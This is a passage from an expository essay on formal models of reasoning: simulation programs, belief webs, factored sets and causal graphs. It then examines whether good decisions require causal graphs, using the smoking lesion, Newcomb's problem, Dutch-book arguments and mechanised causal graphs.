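Reversibility fails in the same example. When Alf is in trouble, intervening to make Bea go keeps Cam at home, and intervening to keep Cam at home makes Bea go. Reversibility then implies that Cam would stay at home if Alf were in trouble and nobody intervened further, but in that case Cam goes.

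Effectiveness still holds, since a variable that the program can't change keeps its value. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) gives complete lists of the laws that remain. These lists contain little beyond effectiveness and ordinary logic applied to the results. The law that each supposition has exactly one outcome holds only for deterministic programs that always halt, because a program that never halts gives no result and one that chooses at random may give several.

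One could object that "Bea goes" is ambiguous in the example, meaning "Bea is already going when Cam looks" in one place and "Bea goes in the end" in the other. Composition holds again if each time has its own variable. Ibeling and Icard agree that this blocks the example, but think it excessive to require everyone to specify the timing. They also point to programs whose inner workings nobody understands. An image generator asked for a cityscape might produce clouds in a blue sky, but asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might produce no clouds.

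The objection seems right about the neighbours, where a broken law is a sign that the model has left something out. But weaker laws are an advantage for describing a reasoner who answers questions by running a mental simulation, since such a reasoner may well give both answers about Cam.

Programs can also create variables while they run, which a graph with a fixed list of variables can't do. Icard imagines an exam at which every student turns out to be prepared, because each has a pencil or there are enough spare ones. Suppose ten students came without pencils, and consider whether everyone would still have been prepared if five more had done the same. If the school always supplies one pencil per student, they would have been. If there happened to be twelve spare pencils, there would have been too few, and in Icard's story nobody would then have got one. A program with a loop over the students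 covers both cases without assuming a maximum number of students.

It can also learn from the observation. If the two arrangements were equally likely beforehand, and supplies that depend on luck are enough only 10% of the time, seeing everyone prepared raises the probability of a reliable supply from 50% to about 91% (1 / 1.1).

Icard defines one variable as a direct cause of another if, with everything else held fixed, changing the first can change the final value of the second. In the program for Alf's neighbours, the arrows from direct causes to their effects form a loop, from Bea's going to Cam's decision, to Cam's going, to Bea's decision and back to Bea's going. Independences are harder to read off such a graph, because two variables may depend on the same coin toss with no arrow between them. The modeller has to include the coin tosses as variables or make sure that each one directly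 affects only one variable.

No general method can decide whether one variable in a program directly causes another. Suppose a program runs another program, P, on X and writes the result to Y. X then directly causes Y only if P gives different results for different inputs, and no method can determine this for every P. There is also no general method for deciding whether a given program makes a given counterfactual true. A bounded reasoner can still find out by running the program, as long as the program halts soon enough.

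Icard uses the same arrows for causes and other kinds of dependence. For example, the number of students determines whether there is a twelfth student, but doesn't cause that student to have a pencil. He finds this convenient for modelling everyday speech, since people may not separate causal from logical dependence very sharply.

It also gives answers about impossible arithmetic. Suppose a program computes 5! by working up from 1!, and we hold its value for 3! at 7 instead of 6. It then gets 4! = 28 and 5! = 140. But another program might multiply 5 by 4, then by 3, and so on, without ever computing 3!, so the same change would leave its answer at 120. These counterfactuals therefore depend on the program as well as the mathematics. They may be fine for predicting what a particular calculator would display, but they don't settle what would be true if 3! were 7.

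### Belief webs

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has informally proposed that an agent is a web of beliefs, in which each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others, except perhaps in an ideally rational agent. He argues that this is a problem for any theory that describes an agent by a single probability distribution. Among these theories he includes causal graphs, Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and active inference, a theory on which the brain acts to make its own predictions come true. He names probabilistic dependency graphs and logical inductors as frameworks that can handle beliefs that aren't all consistent with each other.

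The gardener's opinions about the three paths form a web of this kind, and no joint distribution fits them. But not every incoherent agent needs a web. One could describe the interrupted gardener with the distribution her stored tables define and a list of the calculations she had done. Ngo's claim is stronger for someone like Grok, whose stored tables conflict.

Ngo wants the web to contain concepts built out of other concepts. For example, a person who sees the front half of a cat come round a corner uses the concept of a cat to predict what will appear next. In a dependency graph, arrows connect variables but not other arrows, and a logical inductor's traders set prices for sentences but don't trade in one another. Ngo finds this fixed division into two layers artificial. He doesn't yet know what it would mean for a statement about high-level concepts to be true or false.

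One reader replied that a few fixed layers can be enough, as they are in some branches of mathematics. The reader added that traders can already bet on sentences about the market itself. Ngo agreed about the traders but thought the details could matter. For example, a trader could choose to do the opposite of whatever the market confidently predicts that trader will do.

In a belief web, some beliefs are actions. If someone believes "I will move my arm", the nervous system makes it true. Goals are harder to represent. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't, and gives herself a 25% chance of training. She should then give herself a 12% chance of winning. One way to represent her goal, borrowed from active inference, is to fix that probability higher, say at 28%. Her beliefs become consistent again if she raises her probability of training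 to 75%.

Ngo sees two faults in this. First, if she wants to win, she should be certain to train. Second, if the goal is above 36%, no amount of training can make her beliefs fit, so she has to distort something else. He suggests a gentle upward pull on her belief that she will win, while evidence holds the 36% and 4% in place. Her belief about training isn't held in place, so it can rise almost to 100%. A fully rational agent would be the limit in which the pull is vanishingly weak compared with the evidence.

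Samiei and colleagues propose a related scheme and get more precise results. They add an optimistic table, which gives bad outcomes low probability, and the agent chooses the act that leaves the least inconsistency. Suppose a gardener can plant out her tomatoes today, which is worth 10 without a frost and 0 with one, or wait, which is worth 6. The chance of frost is 60%. If she holds her beliefs about the weather with absolute confidence, she maximises expected value and waits, since planting is worth only 4 on average. If she instead gives the optimistic table absolute weight and her beliefs only limited weight, she pursues the best possible outcome and plants today. She could also reduce the inconsistency by persuading herself that there will be no frost, so it matters which tables she is allowed to change.

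Another reader worried that a belief web could get stuck in a self-fulfilling belief. A candidate who expects to lose an election may campaign so badly that she does lose, and a small boost in confidence may not change the result. Someone suggested that a web with many more beliefs than the problem requires would usually have a way to escape. The reply was that more beliefs also create more ways to get stuck. Other readers asked how to tell actions from beliefs, since every belief is a physical state that affects the world somehow.

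Ngo's proposal also doesn't include an equivalent of deleting an arrow in a causal graph, which a belief web would need in order to avoid treating correlations as causes. For example, Cheryl's bananas and migraines are correlated only through her potassium deficiency. A pull against the belief that she will get a migraine would also weaken the belief that she will eat a banana, and in a belief web that could keep her from eating it.

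### Comparing the four

| | Incoherent beliefs | Deterministic relations | Interventions | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency graphs | Stores and scores them | Tables of zeros and ones | Need to know which arrows are mechanisms | NP-hard in general; easier with small treewidth |
| Factored sets | Excludes them | Central to the theory | Clear for factors only | Very many possible variables |
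| Programs | Allows broken counterfactual laws, but each program's probabilities are coherent if it always halts | Ordinary steps of the program | Defined for every variable | One run may be cheap; general questions are undecidable |
| Belief webs | Expects them | No specific account | No account | Unknown |

These differences matter for the calculators on Mars and Venus, which display the same unknown digit of pi. A dependency graph can copy the causal graph with a logical node, by drawing an arrow from the digit to each display. It can also store a conflicting hunch about one of the displays. In a factored set, the digit and the two displays divide the possibilities in the same way, so they are a single variable. To describe an astronaut sticking a paper 7 over the Mars display, we first have to add possibilities in which that display is wrong. A belief web can link the two displays, but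 can't yet explain why the paper 7 should not affect the Venus display.

A program can most easily represent the paper 7 on the Mars display. It can calculate the digit once and copy it to the displays on Mars and Venus. Holding the Mars display at 7 then leaves the Venus display unchanged, while holding the calculated digit at 7 changes both. But a program could also calculate the digit twice, once for each planet, as the real machines do. Holding one result at 7 would then change only one display. The programmer still has to decide whether to treat the two calculations as one, just as someone drawing a causal graph has to decide whether to give them a single node.

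## Whether choosing well requires a causal graph

A gardener could plan her watering with a dependency graph, a program or a web of beliefs. There is an argument that she should use a causal graph anyway:

1. Good choices depend on what one's acts bring about.
2. A joint distribution doesn't settle what acts bring about.
3. A causal graph is the right way to store the missing information.

Evidential decision theorists deny that an agent has to think separately about what its acts bring about. The other two claims need qualifying too.

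### The smoking lesion

In a standard example, a lesion (a patch of abnormal tissue) causes cancer and also makes people likely to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) discusses a version with a gene in place of the lesion. He traces it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 considered this explanation of the link between smoking and lung cancer without endorsing it.

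Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke, and 90% get cancer whether or not they smoke. Of the people without the lesion, 20% smoke, and 10% get cancer whether or not they smoke. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do, so

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(cancer | don't smoke) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Intervening on smoking deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The chance of having the lesion then stays at 50%, so the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes.

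Ruth's graph is a fork, like the one for Cheryl's banana and migraine. Ruth values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. Under evidential decision theory, smoking is worth −6.4 to her and abstaining −2.6, so she should abstain. Under causal decision theory, smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5, so she should smoke. Causal decision theorists object that by abstaining, Ruth would give up a pleasure just to get good news about a lesion she can't affect.

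Sam accepts the same frequencies but thinks smoking causes the lesion, which causes cancer. His graph is a chain, which fits the same joint distribution as Ruth's fork. But on his graph, smoking raises the chance of cancer from 26% to 74%, so under causal decision theory he shouldn't smoke, although Ruth should.

An act can also cause harm without being correlated with it. Stern describes a gene that makes people smoke and protects them from cancer, in a world where smoking is dangerous. For example, suppose half of people have the gene, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Smoking raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 40% for people with the gene, and from 60% to 90% for people without it. Half of smokers and half of non-smokers then get cancer. Someone who knew only these two figures and followed the evidential rule would treat smoking as harmless.

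The two rules also require different data. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an evidential agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents make the same decision. A causal agent would ideally have an experiment in which an outsider assigns the acts at random.

### Noticing an urge to smoke

Ellery Eells in the 1980s, and Arif Ahmed more recently, defended the evidential rule by asking how the lesion could affect Ruth's choice. The lesion presumably works through something she can notice, such as an urge to smoke. If she already knows she has the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion by choosing to smoke.

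Suppose 87.5% of people with the lesion have the urge, compared with 12.5% of people without it. Suppose also that 90% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. This gives the same smoking rates as before, 80% with the lesion and 20% without. If Ruth notices the urge, her chance of cancer is 80% whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. If she notices no urge, her chance is 20% either way, so smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2. Under the evidential rule, she should now smoke in both cases.

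She doesn't need a causal graph to reach this answer. The evidential rule already requires her to condition on everything she knows, and she doesn't have to work out which of those facts are causes.

But the reply requires very good self-knowledge. If Ruth's impression of whether she has the urge is right only 80% of the time, and she thinks she has it, her chance of cancer is 78% if she smokes and 38% if she doesn't, so the evidential rule again favours abstaining. With these numbers, the rule favours smoking only if her impression is right at least about 98% of the time, and few people know their own motives that well. A deterministic program could have access to its entire source code and still be unable to predict its choice before it finishes calculating.

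Perfect self-knowledge causes a different problem. If Ruth's urge made it certain that she would smoke, abstaining would have probability zero, and the evidential rule would leave its value undefined. This is an extreme form of the problem logical inductors have with actions they rarely take.

The reply is also awkward for evidentialists who want to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows everything about its own inclinations that the predictor knows, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so it should take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

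### Choices as interventions

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between the two theories is misplaced. They think both sides can choose the act with the best conditional expected value, and that the disagreement is about what to condition on. Ruth could condition on the event that she smokes or on an action that causes her to smoke. If she thinks deciding is a kind of intervention, she will condition on the action and get the causal answer.

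In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, researchers pay people to take a supplement, so taking it is no evidence that someone cares about their health. In the same way, a running sprinkler is no evidence about the weather if the gardener switched it on herself.

Ruth can include causes like this payment in her joint distribution. She adds a variable for outside influence on her smoking, with the values "left alone", "made to smoke" and "made to abstain". This variable is independent of the lesion, so her probability of cancer given "made to smoke" is 50%. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention can be understood as particular conditional probabilities.

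So a joint distribution can determine what acts bring about if it includes variables for interventions. But Ruth has to fill in the extra probabilities for those variables, and Sam would fill them in differently. Her causal graph determines them all from five numbers, much as the garden's graph did from eight.

Glymour and Meek's proposal leaves open when agents should see themselves as intervening. According to Stern, Judea Pearl thinks they always should when they make a genuine decision. Stern disagrees and considers a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right in every possible case, not just every actual one. If the agent could intervene on her choice, the prediction would be wrong in some possible cases. There are no such cases, so she can't regard herself as intervening. The most she could do is influence the earlier behaviour on which the predictor relies.

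Stern adds that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to smoke whether or not her choice is an intervention, and she averages over the two possibilities. She should then smoke if she is more than about 79% sure that she is intervening. Whether she is intervening is a factual question about the causes of her choice, and a bounded agent may have little idea of the answer.

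### Bets against an agent with two sets of expectations

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues that an agent loses money if its causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. In his *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an agent must choose a city, and Death has predicted her choice. While choosing, she treats her act as an intervention and gives herself a 50% chance of survival. She therefore accepts when a bookmaker lets her combine her choice with a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Immediately afterwards, she returns to her ordinary probabilities and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers her 0.5 for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives, and she accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel, so she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

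Demski later replaced this argument with one that starts before the decision. We can apply it to Ruth by supposing that a bookmaker offers her a ticket, for stakes too small to affect whether she smokes. He pays her £5 if she smokes and gets cancer, and she pays him £5 if she smokes and doesn't. If she doesn't smoke, the ticket is void. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will smoke, so the ticket is worth

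0.5 × (0.74 × £5 − 0.26 × £5) = £1.20

She buys it for £1. When she decides whether to smoke, she treats smoking as an intervention, and her chance of cancer is then 50%. The ticket is now worth nothing to her if she smokes, and it is void if she doesn't. Whichever act she prefers, she accepts the bookmaker's offer of 50p for the ticket, so she has lost 50p for nothing.

The argument relies on several assumptions:

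- Before she decides, Ruth gives smoking a positive probability. The smaller that probability, the less the bookmaker can take from her. If she is certain that she won't smoke, he can take nothing.
- She uses her ordinary probabilities for bets made before the decision and her causal ones for bets made as part of it.
- Buying the ticket doesn't change how likely she is to smoke or to get cancer.

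Ruth will sell the ticket whichever way she decides, and she could have foreseen this when she bought it. This is a reply to the objection that she learns something when she decides and is entitled to sell a ticket she no longer wants.

A commenter on Demski's first version raised a harder case. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits, which would lose it a further 1,000. The conditional value of going right is therefore −1,010, while the causal value is about −10. A bet that made going right attractive would give the agent an ordinary reason to go right, so doing so would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered by shrinking the stakes. Before the decision, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a promise of 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit. During the decision, it sells this promise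 for a tenth of that price. The bookmaker's profit is tiny, and it hardly seems a reason for the agent to believe that deliberately going right would lose it 1,010.

The bookmaker is not guaranteed a profit from every agent. Suppose an agent always intends to go left, but its steering occasionally slips. If selling the ticket is part of its plan to go left, a slip can interrupt the plan and leave the agent holding the ticket. Demski replies that a decision theory should give good advice to all agents, including unreliable ones, and that causal decision theory advises this one to sell at a loss.

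Glymour and Meek's proposal suggests another way for Ruth to avoid being exploited. If she expects her coming choice to be an intervention, she should already think that smoking would leave her chance of cancer at 50%. The ticket is then worth nothing to her, and she won't buy it. The bookmaker can exploit her only if she expects her future choice to follow the usual correlation and then, while choosing, regards it as exempt. This seems to be a real inconsistency, but she can remove it by changing either set of expectations.

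So the argument supports a requirement that the two sets of expectations agree. Demski doesn't think the later version favours evidential decision theory. An agent could meet the requirement with a causal graph that includes logical nodes, as in functional decision theory, if intervening on the graph gave the same expectations as conditioning.

### A seller who can predict the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who follows causal decision theory and a seller with two boxes that cost $1 each. He may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box is empty, so the buyer must think that at least one of them has at least an even chance of holding $3. Under causal decision theory, that box is worth at least $1.50,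 so he should buy it. But whichever box he buys holds money only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

The day before, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both this offer and the boxes.

The seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, so she can profit even if a causal decision theorist is right that nobody could predict him that well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but he loses about 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Tossing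 a coin might protect the buyer, but causal decision theory never requires him to prefer a coin toss to simply picking a box.

Evidential and functional decision theorists would refuse both boxes. Functional decision theorists use a graph to reach this answer, so the example counts against intervening on the physical act rather than against using graphs.

Losing money in one kind of case may not be much evidence against a decision theory either. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. He adds that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other.

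### Which way the arrow points

Even if an agent needs to know what its actions cause, it might store that knowledge in something other than a causal graph. John Wentworth's *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* compares two circuits, each with a 1,000-ohm resistor. In the first, a power supply holds the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. In the second, a supply holds the current at 1 milliamp, which produces 1 volt across the resistor. An engineer would say that voltage causes current in the first circuit and that current causes voltage in the second, though the voltage and current are the same in both.

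You can tell the circuits apart by swapping in a 2,000-ohm resistor. In the first, the voltage stays at 1 volt and the current falls to 0.5 milliamps. In the second, the current stays at 1 milliamp and the voltage rises to 2 volts. Wentworth concludes that the direction of the arrow is a testable fact about the resistor and its supply together.

Some commenters on the post were less sure that the arrow belongs in the circuit. One pointed out that a current supply is usually a voltage supply with a controller that adjusts the voltage until the current is right, so inside the supply, voltage drives current in both circuits. Wentworth accepted this but compared the supply to a thermostat. A model in which turning the dial changes the room's temperature is a good one for someone who uses the dial, even though the thermostat works through a loop of measuring and heating. Another commenter would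 leave out the arrow altogether, because the description of the circuit gives a set of equations, and solving them gives both voltage and current at once.

For choosing a resistor, equations work as well as the causal graph. Ohm's law and knowledge of what the power supply holds fixed are enough to predict the result of every swap. The graph's arrow conveniently summarizes this information.

In other cases nobody can run the test. Suppose a witness blurts out that the accused took part in a gang fight, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. The accused has the gang's tattoo, and everyone in the gang took part in the fight. In one causal graph, he fought because he was in the gang, so setting "he fought" to false leaves him a gang member, and the jury may still think badly of him. In another, the fight was his initiation into the gang, so setting "he fought" to false means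 he never joined. Both graphs fit the evidence equally well. To decide between them, a juror has to ask what the judge's instruction is for, which neither graph represents.

### Causes relative to the available decisions

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines causes in terms of decisions, rather than decisions in terms of causes. It starts with a list of acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. A set of variables C causes x, relative to some decisions, if in every possible state of the world, any two acts that give C the same values also give x the same value. The definition also requires that no smaller subset of C meets the first condition.

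On this definition, whether one thing causes another can depend on which acts are available. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a person's sex causes breast cancer. Genetic surgery at conception might change both the sex and the risk of cancer, so sex would be a cause relative to that decision. A sex-change operation at birth might change the sex but not the risk, and relative to that decision sex would not be a cause. Their other example is gas in a cylinder with a movable lid. Placing weights on the lid sets the pressure, which then causes the volume, while fixing the lid in place sets the volume, which then causes the pressure. Nobody can do both at once, so no single list of acts lets someone set each variable separately.

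The definition also makes interventions less basic than they are in Pearl's theory, because we already have to know something about causes to tell whether an act sets only one variable. Suppose someone makes a man rich by giving him money that the man knows is stolen. This is an intervention on his wealth alone if he doesn't care where the money came from, but if he does care, it also affects his happiness directly.

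Heckerman and Shachter say that an ordinary influence diagram, which is a network with extra nodes for decisions, is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. The arrows between its other variables don't have to be causal, as long as the diagram gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of each available act. Ruth can only smoke or abstain, so she doesn't need an arrow from the lesion to anything. She only needs to know that her chance of cancer is 50% if she smokes and 50% if she doesn't.

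Answering counterfactual questions requires more than knowing how likely each outcome is under each action. Suppose a doctor knows that 60% of patients recover if she recommends a treatment and 40% if she doesn't. She recommends it and the patient recovers. The chance that he would have recovered anyway could be as high as two thirds, if recommending the treatment never prevents a recovery, or as low as zero, if everyone who recovers with the recommendation would have stayed ill without it.

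She can choose whether to recommend the treatment without knowing this, but she needs to know it if she can also order a test first. Suppose a test would show exactly how each patient would respond. If the recommendation helps 20% of patients and harms no one, the test is worthless, because she should recommend the treatment to everybody. If it helps 60% and harms 40%, the test would let her raise the recovery rate from 60% to 100%. Both cases fit her two original numbers. Heckerman and Shachter solve this by adding variables for how each outcome would respond to its causes, which also lets them put a limit on what such a test is worth.

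A reasoner with a short, fixed list of acts can therefore choose well with just a table of their results. A causal graph becomes more useful as the list grows, because it predicts the results of acts that nobody has tried. A program or the engineer's equations can also do this.

David Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses no graph. His agent assigns probabilities to dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how everything the agent cares about depends on what it does. To evaluate an act, the agent averages the act's value under each hypothesis, weighted by their probabilities. Stern agrees with the philosopher James Joyce that people can't entertain hypotheses this detailed, and suggests that they instead assign probabilities to causal graphs with chances attached.

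This suits someone who isn't sure whether Ruth or Sam is right. If she shares Ruth's values, she should smoke only if she gives Sam's graph a probability below about 21%. At 30%, she should abstain, because smoking has an expected utility of −4.72 and abstaining has one of −4.28. She uses causal graphs to decide, but no single graph over smoking, lesion and cancer represents her beliefs.

### One graph for several decision theories

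MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which can describe evidential, causal and functional decision theory. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines its probability table. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on how the agent decides. To describe Ruth's case, we can let the lesion influence her decision rule.

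| Theory | Operation in the graph | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on the decision | One box | Abstain |
| Causal | Intervene on the decision | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | Intervene on the decision rule | One box | Smoke |

In Newcomb's problem, only an intervention on the decision cuts the link between the act and the prediction. For Ruth, intervening on the rule cuts the arrow from the lesion, so her chance of having the lesion stays at 50%. (The table assumes that she hasn't noticed any urge.)

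This is some evidence that graphs are a good language for decision theory, since a joint distribution over the ordinary variables can't express the difference between intervening on a decision and intervening on the rule behind it. But an evidential decision theorist can use the whole graph and ignore the direction of every arrow, because conditioning needs only the joint distribution. We can write all three theories as graphs, but that doesn't show that an agent needs a graph to follow each one.

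The notation also doesn't resolve the hardest disagreement. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs for an agent who plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the first, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' decision rules, and changing one rule doesn't change the other. In the second, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to its twin's, because changing the rule means changing what the shared code does wherever it runs. An agent who intervenes on its rule should defect according to the first graph and cooperate according to the second. Both graphs predict that the twins will always do the same thing, so no one could tell from their past games which graph to use.
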